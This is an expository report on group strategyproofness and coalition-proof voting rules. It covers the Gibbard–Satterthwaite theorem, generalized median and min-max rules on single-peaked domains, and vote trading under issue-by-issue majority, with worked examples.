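# Group strategyproofness and coalition-proof mechanisms in social choice

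## What it means for a group to manipulate a rule

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the preferences of many people into one decision, such as the winner of an election or the size of a budget. These procedures rely on what people report, and people can misreport. Economists call a misreport that gets a person a better result a manipulation, and they call a procedure strategyproof if no one can ever manipulate it alone. Even under a strategyproof procedure, the members of a party, or two neighbours, may agree beforehand on what each will report and so reach a result that none of them could have reached alone. A procedure is group strategyproof if no group can gain from such an agreement. Coalition-proofness is a more lenient standard, under which an agreement counts as a threat only if its members would keep it.

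Suppose five people must choose a level of spending on a public service, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each has an ideal level, their peak, and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. The peaks are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If the group adopts the mean of the reports and everyone is honest, the result is 5.4. If the people with peaks at 8 and 9 both report 10, the mean rises to 6.0, which they both prefer. Either could also gain by misreporting alone, but by less. For example, if only the person with the peak at 8 reports 10, the mean rises to 5.8.

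Now suppose the group uses the median, the middle of the five reports. Honest reports give 5. If the people at 8 and 9 both report 10, the median is still 5. They can change it only by reporting something below 5, which lowers it and makes them both worse off. To raise it, they would need someone whose peak is 5 or lower to misreport too, and that person would be worse off. The same reasoning works for any set of peaks.

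*On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) uses the mean as its example of a rule that people can manipulate even though it is efficient when they are honest, meaning that no other level would suit everybody better.

A manipulated result may be no worse than an honest one, but Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons for concern. Voters who know a lot about how others will vote cast more effective ballots than those who know little. Working out how to misreport takes effort that people could have spent on something else. A popular candidate may lose because everyone expects the candidate to lose, and the ballots then don't show how popular the candidate was. Manipulation by groups raises the further worry that the best-organised group gains the advantage. Barberà and colleagues point out,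 however, that honest voting sometimes produces a result that every voter dislikes, and that all the voters can then fix it by misreporting together. They conclude that misreporting by a group is not always harmful.

### The definitions

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the people and $A$ the set of possible outcomes. Person $i$ has a preference $R_i$, a ranking of the outcomes that allows ties. We write $x \, R_i \, y$ if $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $x \, P_i \, y$ if $i$ likes $x$ strictly more. A **profile** $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$ lists everyone's true or reported preferences. The **domain** $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preferences that the theorist assumes people may hold. In the example above, it contains only single-peaked preferences. A **rule**, or social choice function, $f$ assigns one outcome to every profile of preferences in $\mathcal{D}$. Economists usually call a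 procedure a mechanism when it also sets payments or takes messages other than preferences.

A **coalition** $S$ is any non-empty set of people in $N$, and it can be a single person or all of $N$. $(R'_S, R_{-S})$ is the profile in which the members of $S$ report $R'_S$ and everyone else reports as in $R$.

A rule is **strategyproof** if, for every person $i$, every profile $R$ and every alternative report $R'_i$ in the domain,

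$$f(R_i, R_{-i}) \; R_i \; f(R'_i, R_{-i}).$$

The profile $R$ ranges over everything the others might report, honest or not. Under a strategyproof rule, a person therefore doesn't need to know anything about the others to choose a report, because the truth is always a best report.

A rule is **weakly group strategyproof** if there is no coalition $S$, profile $R$ and joint misreport $R'_S$ such that

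$$f(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; P_i \; f(R) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

It is **strongly group strategyproof** if there is no coalition $S$, profile $R$ and joint misreport $R'_S$ such that

$$f(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; R_i \; f(R) \ \text{ for every } i \in S, \quad \text{and} \quad f(R'_S, R_{-S}) \; P_j \; f(R) \ \text{ for some } j \in S.$$

Weak group strategyproofness rules out joint misreports from which every member of the coalition gains. Strong group strategyproofness also rules out those from which at least one member gains and no member loses, so it implies the weak condition. For a coalition of one person, both conditions reduce to strategyproofness, so weak group strategyproofness implies strategyproofness.

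The extra cases all involve indifferent members. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026) give an example in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*. A group must choose a level between 0 and 1, and some members may be indifferent among all levels. If person 1 cares, the rule picks her peak, the level she likes best. If she does not, it picks 0 when person 2 strictly prefers 0 to 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose person 1 does not care, and person 2's peak is 0.5 but he prefers 1 to 0. Honest reports give 1. If person 1 instead reports a peak of 0.5, the outcome is 0.5, which is better for person 2 and no worse for her, so the rule violates the strong condition.

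Neither this manipulation nor any other violates weak group strategyproofness. A coalition that includes person 1 can never make all its members strictly better off, because she either already has her ideal outcome or is indifferent. A coalition without her can at most switch the outcome between 0 and 1, and only by changing the report of person 2, who already gets whichever he prefers.

The distinction disappears when nobody is ever indifferent between two different outcomes. If a joint misreport makes one member strictly better off, the outcome has changed, so every other member must be better or worse off. Barberà and colleagues mostly assume there is no such indifference, but they add that the distinction becomes essential when a rule allocates private goods. For example, a person who cares only about her own house is indifferent between all allocations that give her the same one, whatever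 her neighbours get.

The right condition to require depends on how we expect indifferent people to behave. Someone who neither gains nor loses from a lie has no reason of her own to join it, but a small favour may be enough to recruit her.

### One name for two conditions

Authors use the phrase "group strategyproof" for both the strong and the weak condition, and the mathematics often depends on which one they mean. De and colleagues use the unqualified term for the strong condition, as does *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026), a paper on the exchange of houses. Barberà and colleagues write "(weakly) group strategy-proof" for the weak condition. Basile, Rao and Rao (2022) also adopt the weak condition in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, and mention that other writers call it "coalitional strategy-proofness".

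The adjectives can also mislead. Barberà and colleagues and Basile and colleagues both say that a coalition *strongly* manipulates a rule when every member strictly gains, so a rule that no coalition can strongly manipulate is *weakly* group strategyproof. Informal summaries often leave the definition unclear. The abstract of *Individual versus group strategy proofedness*, by Berga, Moreno and Barberà, describes the property as the absence of groups that can manipulate the outcome "to their own benefit", which fits either definition. A theorem about group strategyproofness is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies the condition, and from here on this report labels each result "weakly" or "strongly".

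### What a definition leaves open

The two formulas specify only part of what a coalition can do. How much protection a rule gives in practice also depends on four other factors.

Definitions of group strategyproofness differ in the size of the coalitions they cover. The general definitions cover groups of every size, up to the whole population, although large groups are hard to assemble. De and colleagues define *pairwise* strategyproofness, which applies the strong condition to coalitions of at most two people. They argue that two people can coordinate far more easily than a crowd, which may lack the necessary information or institutions. Berga and colleagues use an intermediate condition, k-size strategyproofness, which covers coalitions of up to k members. Lowering the cap makes the condition formally weaker, but it does not always admit more rules. On the domain that De and colleagues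 study, with at least three people and a rule under which every level is attainable, if no coalition of one or two people can manipulate the rule, no larger coalition can either.

The definitions also leave out money. They compare only outcomes, so a member who gets a worse outcome counts as having lost. In the opening example, the people at 8 and 9 could pay the person at 5 to report 8. The reports would then be 2, 3, 8, 8 and 9, with a median of 8. Neither definition counts this as a violation, because the person at 5 dislikes the new level, but a large enough payment could leave all three better off. Resistance to coalitions that can make side payments is a separate and much more demanding property.

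The definitions apply to one profile at a time, as if the coalition could see everybody's preferences before deciding what to report. For a single person this makes no difference, because a report that is best in every case is also best on average, whatever the person believes about the others. The same reasoning does not hold for groups. Suppose three people use the median rule. Person A has a peak at 2 and person B at 8, and they know this about each other, but person C's peak is either 0 or 10 with equal chance. If all are honest, the result is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. If A and B agree to report 5, the result is 5 in both. The agreement never benefits both of them once C's peak is known, because the move from 2 to 5 hurts A and the move from 8 to 5 hurts B. But before they learn C's peak, each can either agree and get a result exactly 3 away from their own peak, or be honest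 and have an even chance of a result 0 or 6 away. Anyone who minds a distance of 6 more than twice as much as a distance of 3 will prefer the agreement.

Strategyproofness protects against misreports both at the *interim* stage, when people know only their own private information, and at the *ex post* stage, when everything is known. In *Robust group strategy-proofness*, Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021) point out that the usual group condition applies only ex post. They propose a stronger version under which no group benefits from misreporting at the interim stage either.

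The formulas do not require that each member of a group would want to keep to a joint misreport, so they count some threats that would probably never materialise. The pair who report 10 under the mean pose a real threat, since either of them would only lower the result by going back to an honest report. Other agreements would fail because a member could gain by breaking the agreement while the rest kept to it. The theory of coalition-proof equilibrium deals with this difference.

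### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

For most purposes, no alternative to the mean is immune to manipulation for every set of preferences people might have. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. Suppose that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order, and that the rule picks a single outcome from these rankings without using chance. Then at least one of three things is true: some fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, no more than two outcomes are ever possible, or a single person can sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem in much this form and notes that it holds whether or not people may express ties.

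Conitzer and Walsh illustrate the third possibility with a small case. Three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet. One voter ranks a first and another ranks b first. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, the three options tie and a, her least favourite, wins. If she puts b first, b wins. One can change plurality to prevent this particular manipulation, but by the theorem, any change that leaves three possible winners and no dictator will allow another.

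The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about manipulation by individuals, but it also applies to groups because a single person counts as a coalition. On an unrestricted domain, every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible outcomes therefore fails even weak group strategyproofness, and so fails any stronger version too.

The remaining option is to give up one of the assumptions. One can allow only two possible outcomes, as in a referendum, or let the rule use chance, which Gibbard later examined and found disappointing. One can also drop the assumption that people may hold any preferences. Barberà and colleagues describe two lines of research that grew out of the theorem. In the first, researchers study voting as a game in which everyone plays strategically. In the second, they look for settings where people's preferences plausibly have some structure and study which rules are strategyproof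 there.

Restricting preferences helps because each of the conditions above must hold at every profile in the domain, so a smaller domain leaves fewer situations in which someone might want to lie. Without single-peaked preferences, even the median rule can be manipulated. Suppose the person at 9 in the opening example wants the public service done lavishly or else hardly at all, so that 9 is her first choice but she prefers 3 to 5. Her preferences are then not single-peaked. If she reports 0, the reports are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the median drops from 5 to 3, which she prefers. Someone with single-peaked preferences and a peak at 9 would not want to tell this lie, because they would prefer 5 to 3.

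A domain restriction is thus an assumption about voters' preferences, and a rule that depends on it may be open to manipulation if the assumption is false. Conitzer and Walsh stress that a designer cannot make preferences single-peaked when they are not. Rejecting all other ballots only forces voters with other preferences to misreport them. Some restrictions also yield rules that resist manipulation by individuals but not by groups. According to Barberà and colleagues, single-peaked preferences on one scale allow rules that resist both, but when voters elect several members to a club by a fixed quota of votes, groups can often gain by misreporting even though individuals cannot.

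## The median rule on a single scale

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black observed that many collective choices lie along one line. The options may be amounts of a public service, or candidates whom every voter would place in the same order from left to right. In such cases it is often plausible that people's preferences are single-peaked. In symbols, if $p_i$ is the peak of person $i$ and $x$ and $y$ are any two options,

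$$y < x \le p_i \ \text{ or } \ p_i \le x < y \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x \, P_i \, y.$$

The definition does not restrict how a person ranks options on opposite sides of the peak. Someone with a peak at 5 must prefer 6 to 8 and 4 to 1, but she may rank 8 above or below 4. People need to agree only on the order of the options. The scale can be continuous or a short list. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves the main theorems for any set of at least two points on a line.

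Black showed that, when the number of voters is odd, the median peak wins a majority vote against any other option. Everyone whose peak is at or to the left of the median prefers the median to any option on its right, and those people are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its left. With an even number of voters, the two middle peaks can differ, so the median rule needs a way to choose between them.

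### Why no group can gain

Let the number of people $n$ be odd, and let $m$ be the median when everyone in a coalition $S$ is honest. Suppose the members of $S$ misreport together and the result moves right, to some $m' > m$.

Since $m$ was the middle report, at least $(n+1)/2$ reports were at or to the left of $m$. The middle report is now $m'$, which is to the right of $m$, so at most $(n-1)/2$ reports are now at or to the left of $m$. At least one person has therefore moved her report from that side to the right of $m$. Only members of $S$ changed their reports, so she belongs to $S$, and her earlier report was her true peak. Her peak is therefore at or to the left of $m$, so she strictly prefers $m$ to $m'$ and the coalition's misreporting makes her worse off.

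The same argument with left and right exchanged covers a move to the left, and if the result does not move, nobody gains. So every joint misreport that changes the result leaves at least one member of the coalition strictly worse off, and the median rule is strongly group strategyproof on the single-peaked domain.

In an assembly of 101 people, even the fifty with the highest peaks could not raise the result by all reporting the top of the scale.

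### Phantom votes

The proof did not depend on the preferences of anyone outside the coalition. The outsiders' reports only had to stay where they were. A designer can therefore add votes of her own, fix them before anyone reports, and take the median of the whole list. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan described such fixed votes as the peaks of "phantom" voters. With phantoms $b_1, \dots, b_k$, where $n + k$ is odd, the rule is

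$$f(R) = \text{med}\{p_1, \dots, p_n, b_1, \dots, b_k\}.$$

The same proof works with phantoms because, like voters outside the coalition, they never change their reports. Every median rule with phantoms, called a generalized median, is therefore strongly group strategyproof on the single-peaked domain.

In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved a converse for rules that use only the peaks and are anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if people swap reports. If people may hold any single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of the $n$ peaks and $n+1$ phantoms. If it must also be efficient, $n-1$ phantoms are enough. Moulin noted that the theorems remain true with group strategyproofness in place of strategyproofness. Weymark defines group strategyproofness in the weak sense, but by the proof above the theorems also hold for the strong sense. On this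 domain, then, every anonymous, peaks-only rule that protects against manipulation by individuals also protects against manipulation by groups.

Efficiency requires $n-1$ phantoms rather than $n+1$ because $n+1$ phantoms can fix the result regardless of the voters' peaks. If a designer puts six phantoms at 4 and there are five voters, the result is 4 even when every voter's peak is 9. Nobody can manipulate a constant result, but here everybody would prefer 9. On a single scale, a result is efficient exactly when it lies between the lowest and the highest peak. With $n-1$ phantoms the list has $2n-1$ entries, and the median is the $n$th from either end. Since there are fewer than $n$ phantoms, at least one real peak lies at or below the result and at least one lies at or above it, so the result is efficient.

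The table shows the result for each of four sets of phantoms when the peaks are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. An efficient rule for five people has four phantoms, so the result is the fifth smallest of the nine peaks and phantoms.

| Phantoms | All nine numbers in order | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 3, **5**, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 5 | picks the ordinary median |
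| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 2, **3**, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 3 | picks the second-lowest peak |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6, **6**, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 6 | keeps a default of 6 unless all peaks lie on one side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 2, 3, 4, **5**, 6, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | equals the mean when everyone reports 0 or 10 |

The phantoms in the second row select a quantile of the peaks. The highest level that at least four of the five people want to reach or exceed is 3, so these phantoms suit a group that wants to require a four-fifths majority for every increase in spending. In general, $k-1$ phantoms at the top of the scale and $n-k$ at the bottom select the $k$th-lowest peak.

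When all the phantoms are at 6, the outcome is 6 unless every voter's peak is on the same side of 6. In that case, the outcome is the peak nearest 6. Peaks of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 would give 7. De and colleagues call this a target rule.

With the evenly spaced phantoms in the last row, the median rule behaves much like the mean. If three people report 0 and two report 10, both rules give 4. But the people at 8 and 9 cannot gain by reporting 10, whereas they could under the mean.

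### Where the phantoms come from

Moulin's converse is harder to prove than the group result, but its main idea is simple. If everyone else's reports are fixed, one person can reach a set of results by varying her report, and a strategyproof rule must give her the best of them when she reports honestly. Weymark shows that, when the rule uses only peaks, this set is a closed interval $[\alpha, \beta]$. Her best point in it is her peak $p_i$ if the peak lies inside, and the nearer endpoint otherwise. In both cases, this point is $\text{med}\{p_i, \alpha, \beta\}$.

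Now take two people on a scale from 0 to 10, and write $f(x, y)$ for the result when they report $x$ and $y$. For the first person, $\alpha$ is the result when she reports 0 and $\beta$ the result when she reports 10. Both depend on the second person's report, and he too must get his best attainable result in each case. So

$$\alpha = \text{med}\{p_2, f(0,0), f(0,10)\}, \qquad \beta = \text{med}\{p_2, f(10,0), f(10,10)\}.$$

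If the rule is anonymous, $f(0,10) = f(10,0)$, so only three numbers are left: $f(0,0)$, $f(0,10)$ and $f(10,10)$. These are the phantoms, and the rule is the median of these phantoms and the two peaks.

The same holds for larger groups. Each phantom is the result the rule gives when some number of people report the bottom of the scale and the rest report the top. A designer can therefore choose the phantoms by deciding, for each $k$ from 0 to $n$, what the result should be when $k$ people report the bottom and the rest report the top. Strategyproofness then determines the result in every other case.

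The median formula also appears when people divide a fixed total and each cares only about their own share. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, shows that under a strategyproof rule, if a person's share depends on her own preference only through her peak, then her share is the median of her peak, the share she would get by reporting a very low peak, and the share she would get by reporting a very high one. Moulin (2017) points out that efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness together allow only one rule for dividing a fixed amount, whereas for voting on a line they allow the whole family of generalized medians, with its free choice of phantoms.

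### Rules that treat people unequally

Some groups do not want to count everyone equally. Without anonymity, the phantoms give way to one parameter $a_S$ for every subset $S$ of the people, including the empty set, which makes $2^n$ in all. A larger set never has a higher parameter than a smaller set that it contains. Moulin showed that the strategyproof rules that use only peaks are the min-max rules:

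$$f(R) = \min_{S \subseteq N} \ \max\Big\{a_S, \ \max_{i \in S} p_i\Big\}.$$

The parameter $a_S$ is the lowest ceiling that the members of $S$ can impose on the result, whatever everyone else reports. If they all report $a_S$ or less, the result cannot exceed $a_S$. If some of their peaks are higher than $a_S$, honest reports from all of them keep the result from exceeding the highest of those peaks. The result is the lowest ceiling that any set of people imposes in this way.

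For two people on the scale from 0 to 10, the parameters could be $a_\emptyset = 10$, $a_{\{1\}} = 4$, $a_{\{2\}} = 7$ and $a_{\{1,2\}} = 0$. If person 1 has a peak at 2 and person 2 has one at 9, the result is $\min\{10, 4, 9, 9\} = 4$. If they exchange peaks, it is $\min\{10, 9, 7, 9\} = 7$. Person 1 alone can lower the result to 4, while person 2 alone can lower it only to 7. Dictatorship is an extreme case, in which $a_S$ is 0 for every set that contains the dictator and 10 for every other set. If $a_S$ depends only on the size of $S$, there are at most $n+1$ different parameters, which are the phantoms of the anonymous rule.

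The Iranian Oil Consortium adopted a rule of this type in 1954 to set yearly output. Each company voted for a level, and the consortium chose the highest level at which companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that much or more. Any group of companies with more than 30% of the shares could therefore keep output from exceeding the highest level that any of its members wanted. In the formula, $a_S$ is the bottom of the scale if the group $S$ holds more than 30% of the shares, and the top otherwise.

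Min-max rules are also strongly group strategyproof, however unequally they distribute power, because any joint misreport that changes the result leaves someone in the group worse off. Suppose honest reports give $m$ and a joint misreport raises the result to $m'$. Some set $S$ imposed the ceiling $m$, so $a_S$ and all the peaks in $S$ were at or below $m$. For that ceiling to rise, someone in $S$ must report above $m$, and the result moves further from her peak. If the misreport instead lowers the result, some set $T$ imposes a ceiling $m' < m$ that it did not impose before. Someone in $T$ must then have a true peak at $m$ or above and a report at $m'$ or below, so she is worse off too.

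### What the theorems assume

Moulin restricted his theorems to rules that use only peaks. Weymark shows that, for a strategyproof rule, this is equivalent to requiring that the possible outcomes form an interval. Efficient rules meet this condition, but a vote between two fixed options does not. Suppose the five people with peaks at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 choose between 3 and 8 by majority, and a tie goes to 3. The person at 5 may be indifferent between the two, since they lie on opposite sides of her peak. If she abstains, the vote is tied and 3 wins. If she claims to prefer 8, then 8 wins, so the people at 8 and 9 are better off and she is no worse off. The vote is therefore not strongly group strategyproof, but it is weakly so, because no coalition can make all of its members better off.

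Berga and Moreno (2008), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, connect this gap with non-bossiness, which means that nobody can change the result without becoming better or worse off. They prove that the min-max rules are the only strategyproof rules with this property on the single-peaked domain. So under a min-max rule, a person with a single-peaked preference cannot change the result to help someone else while remaining indifferent herself.

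The assumption that preferences are single-peaked matters more in practice. Suppose that in the profile 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 the people at 2 and 3 both report 10. The reports become 5, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and the median moves from 5 to 9. If their preferences are single-peaked, both are worse off.

People with other preferences might well make this move. Suppose a bridge costs 9, and spending any amount between 3 and 9 buys only an unfinished bridge, which is useless. The people at 2 and 3 would like a few small repairs best, a finished bridge next, and an unfinished one least, and they would rather waste 5 than 8. If only one of them reports 10, the result is 8, which is worse for that person than 5. If both do, they get the bridge. Neither can gain alone at this profile, but the pair can, and their ballots would be identical to those of two people who sincerely want to spend 10.

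How far one can relax single-peakedness depends on the rule. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies the largest sets of preferences on which each generalized median voter scheme stays strategyproof. These sets satisfy a qualified form of single-peakedness that depends on how the rule distributes power. Under dictatorship, for example, preferences can take any shape, since the dictator gets her favourite and the other reports have no effect.

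Weymark cites work by Jordi Massó and Inés Moreno de Barreda on people who always prefer the option closer to their peak, even when the options lie on opposite sides of it. Under this narrower assumption, more rules are strategyproof, including some whose results jump at certain points. The results of min-max rules never jump on a continuous scale. Moulin's list is therefore complete only if people may weigh the two sides of their peak in any way they like.

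### How far a group can shift the median

There is also a limit on what a group can do that does not depend on its members' preferences. Put the honest reports in order, $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_n$, with $n$ odd, so that the median is $q_k$ with $k = (n+1)/2$. If $c$ people change their reports in any way, and $c$ is less than $k$, the new median $m'$ satisfies

$$q_{k-c} \ \le \ m' \ \le \ q_{k+c}.$$

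For the upper limit, at least $k+c$ of the honest reports are at or below $q_{k+c}$. The coalition can move at most $c$ of them above it, so at least $k$ remain. These are a majority, so the median is also at or below $q_{k+c}$. The lower limit follows in the same way. The bound is exact because if $c$ people from the bottom of the list report the top of the scale, the median moves up by exactly $c$ places. The pair who moved it from 5 to 9 shifted it from the third place to the fifth. A coalition of $k$ people, a bare majority, can put the result anywhere on the scale.

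The distance that $c$ places cover on the scale depends on how many people have peaks near the median. If 101 people have peaks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, the median is 5, and ten people can move it to 6 at most. But if 51 people have peaks at 2 and 50 have peaks at 8, one person with a peak at 2 can move the median to 8 by reporting 8. An average with a cap on each person's influence instead limits the distance a group can move the outcome.

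Changing a report has twice the effect of adding one, because the changed report leaves one side of the median and joins the other. If ten outsiders added ballots at 10 to the evenly spread assembly, the median of the 111 ballots would be the 56th, which is 5.5, not 6.

Phantoms count as entries in the list, so a designer can use them to steady the result. With four phantoms at 6 and peaks at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the result stays at 6 even if the people at 2 and 3 both report 10. Raising it takes all three people below 6, and if they all report 10, it becomes 8. The two people above 6 can lower it to 5 by reporting 5 or less. The phantoms also make the result respond less to honest changes of opinion.

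### Flat tops

Some people have a range of best points instead of one. A resident may be equally happy with any budget between 5 and 8 and like other budgets less the further they are from that range. Economists call such a preference single-plateaued. According to Weymark, Dolors Berga showed in 1998 that the strategyproof rules that use only people's sets of best points still have the min-max form. Each rule first picks one point from each person's plateau, using a strategyproof method, and then treats these points as peaks.

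The simplest method is to treat the left end of every plateau as the peak. Suppose four people have peaks at 2, 3, 8 and 9, and the fifth is the resident with the plateau from 5 to 8. The rule counts her peak as 5, so the median is 5. If she instead reports a peak at 8 to help the person whose peak is there, the reports are 2, 3, 8, 8 and 9, and the median is 8. He gets his favourite level and she is as happy as before, so the rule is not strongly group strategyproof.

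The median rule is still weakly group strategyproof when it uses the left end of each agent's plateau. To move the result right, a coalition needs a member whose left end is at or below the current result and who reports a point above it. The current result is either on her plateau or to the right of it, so she cannot gain from the move. To move the result left, the coalition needs a member whose plateau starts at or to the right of the current result, and the move makes her worse off.

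Berga and Moreno show that no other choice of points would restore non-bossiness, because only constant rules are non-bossy on the single-plateaued domain. A plateau may stretch over the whole scale, and a person with such a plateau is never affected by the result, so a non-bossy rule has to give the same result whatever she reports instead. If everyone starts with such a plateau and people switch to other preferences one at a time, the result never changes, so it is the same at every profile. Under any rule that responds to people's reports, someone can therefore sometimes change the result without making herself worse off. The change need not help anyone else, so this alone doesn't rule out strong group strategyproofness when some people are indifferent.

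## Voting on several issues at once

A council may have to settle several questions, such as whether a library opens on Sundays and whether a street closes to cars. The simplest procedure is to hold a separate vote on each. If voters have separable preferences (defined below), separate votes prevent manipulation by individuals. Unlike the median rule on a single scale, they do not prevent manipulation by groups, whose members can trade votes on one question for votes on another.

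### Issue-by-issue majority

Suppose an odd number of people vote yes or no on each of several issues, and the majority decides each issue separately. An outcome is then a list of answers. Even two issues have four possible outcomes, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, issue-by-issue majority cannot be strategyproof if people may rank the outcomes in any order. The usual restriction is that preferences are separable, which means that a person's preferred answer on one issue does not depend on the answers to the others. For example, someone has separable preferences on two issues if they want the library open on Sundays whether or not the street closes, and want the street closed whether or not the library opens.

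Under this restriction, no single voter can gain by lying. On each issue, the others' ballots either settle the outcome, and her vote makes no difference, or leave it to her, and she gets the answer she votes for. Her vote on one issue has no effect on any other, so an honest ballot is a best ballot whatever the others do.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, study voters who choose a subset of a list of objects, which amounts to a yes-or-no decision on each. Every object has its own family of winning coalitions, and the rule selects the object if at least one of these coalitions supports it. Adding people to a winning coalition never makes it lose. For issue-by-issue majority, the winning coalitions are all the groups with more than half of the voters. A designer could instead require two thirds for some objects, or give one person a veto over other objects.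 If people may have any separable preferences, these rules are exactly the strategyproof ones that can select any subset.

When preferences are not separable, a single voter can manipulate issue-by-issue majority voting. Suppose one of three voters most wants a new stadium with a tram line to it, would next prefer neither, and least wants one without the other. The other two voters disagree about the stadium and both oppose the tram. If she votes for both projects, the town builds a stadium without a tram. If she votes against the stadium, the town builds neither, which she prefers.

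### How two people trade votes

Let there be two issues, $x$ and $y$, each set to $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no. They could be two motions before a committee, or two settings of a shared AI model on which its users vote. Three people value an outcome $(x, y)$ as follows:

$$A:\ 3x - y, \qquad B:\ -x + 3y, \qquad C:\ -x - y.$$

Voter A wants yes on the first issue and no on the second, and she cares three times as much about the first. Voter B wants the opposite on each issue and cares three times as much about the second. Voter C wants no on both. All three have separable preferences.

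| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Ballots that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,-1)$ | −2 | −2 | 2 | everyone votes honestly |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | A and B both vote yes on both issues |
| $(-1,1)$ | −4 | 4 | 0 | only A switches to yes on both |
| $(1,-1)$ | 4 | −4 | 0 | only B switches to yes on both |

If all three vote honestly, both motions fail by two votes to one. If A and B vote yes on both motions, both pass, and A and B each go from −2 to 2. Neither could have gained alone. A already votes yes on the first motion and loses, so by herself she can change only the result of the second, where she already gets what she wants. B is in the same position with the motions swapped.

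Since A and B both strictly gain, issue-by-issue majority violates even weak group strategyproofness.

As with the median on a single scale, any joint misreport that changes the outcome on one issue hurts some member of the coalition on that issue. To turn the first issue from no to yes, for example, a member who prefers no must vote yes, and that member loses on that issue. The coalition can make up for this loss on a second issue. B loses 2 when the first motion passes and gains 6 when the second does, and for A it is the reverse. A coalition can therefore gain only if it changes at least two issues and every member who gives way on one gains more on another.

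Few people need to vote dishonestly to change the outcome. Suppose that in an assembly of 101, 40 people of type A support only the first motion, 40 of type B support only the second, and 21 of type C oppose both. If everyone votes honestly, both motions fail by 61 to 40. If 11 type A voters also vote yes on the second motion and 11 type B voters also vote yes on the first, both pass by 51 to 50, and all 22 prefer this to the defeat of both motions.

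Whether the trade is bad overall depends on how much C loses. If the three people's values are comparable, the trade between A and B raises the total from −2 to 2. But if C cared five times as much and valued outcomes at $-5x-5y$, the trade would lower the total from 6 to −6, and A and B would still have the same reason to make it.

Changing the threshold within the family of rules that Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou describe does not remove the problem. If A and B form a committee that must be unanimous for a yes, honest voting gives $(-1,-1)$, and both would again do better by voting yes on everything. Letting a single person decide each issue also fails. If B decides the first issue and A the second, each says no, though each would say yes in return for the other's yes.

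With a third issue, honest voting can even produce a result that everybody dislikes. Suppose A, B and C each care most about a different issue. For each person, a yes on that issue is worth 3 and a no −3, while a yes on either of the other two is worth −1 and a no 1. Every issue fails by two votes to one, and each person ends with $-3+1+1=-1$. If all three passed, each would have $3-1-1=1$.

With two issues, an odd number of voters and no indifference, every voter can never prefer the same alternative to the result of majority voting on each issue. Changing the answer on one issue hurts the majority who chose it. Changing both could suit everybody only if every voter were in the minority on at least one issue, which is impossible because each minority has fewer than half of the voters. The same divide between two dimensions and more appears in a wide class of voting problems. As Yu (2026)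 reports in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe proved in 2007 that strategyproof and efficient rules in this class are almost dictatorial when there are more than two dimensions.

### Medians on several scales

Voters sometimes choose several levels, such as how much to spend on parks and on roads, instead of answering several yes-or-no questions. The coordinate-wise median sets each level at the median of the voters' reports for it.

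The matching assumption extends single-peakedness to several scales. Each person has one best point, her peak, and prefers a point $z$ to a different point $w$ whenever $z$ lies between $w$ and her peak on every scale, endpoints included. People who want the smallest straight-line distance between the result and their peak satisfy this condition, and so do people who want the smallest sum of distances on the separate scales, with any positive weights. Someone who wants less spent on roads the more the town spends on parks does not satisfy it.

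Suppose each voter likes an outcome at least as much as another whenever it lies between her peak and the other outcome on every scale. Then no voter can manipulate the coordinate-wise median alone, because on each scale a misreport either leaves the median where it was or moves it further from her peak. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti prove in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* that, on this domain, every strategyproof rule that makes all outcomes attainable is a generalized median voter scheme, which applies a min-max rule to each scale.

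Groups can still gain by trading concessions across issues. Suppose A's peak is at (10, 0), B's at (0, 10) and C's at (0, 0), and each voter prefers results closer to their peak in straight-line distance. Honest reports give (0, 0), which is 10 away from both A's and B's peaks. If A and B both report (5, 5), the result is (5, 5), about 7.1 away from each peak. They may not keep such an agreement, however. *Single-Peakedness and Coalition-Proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1998) proves that multidimensional generalized median voter schemes are coalition-proof.

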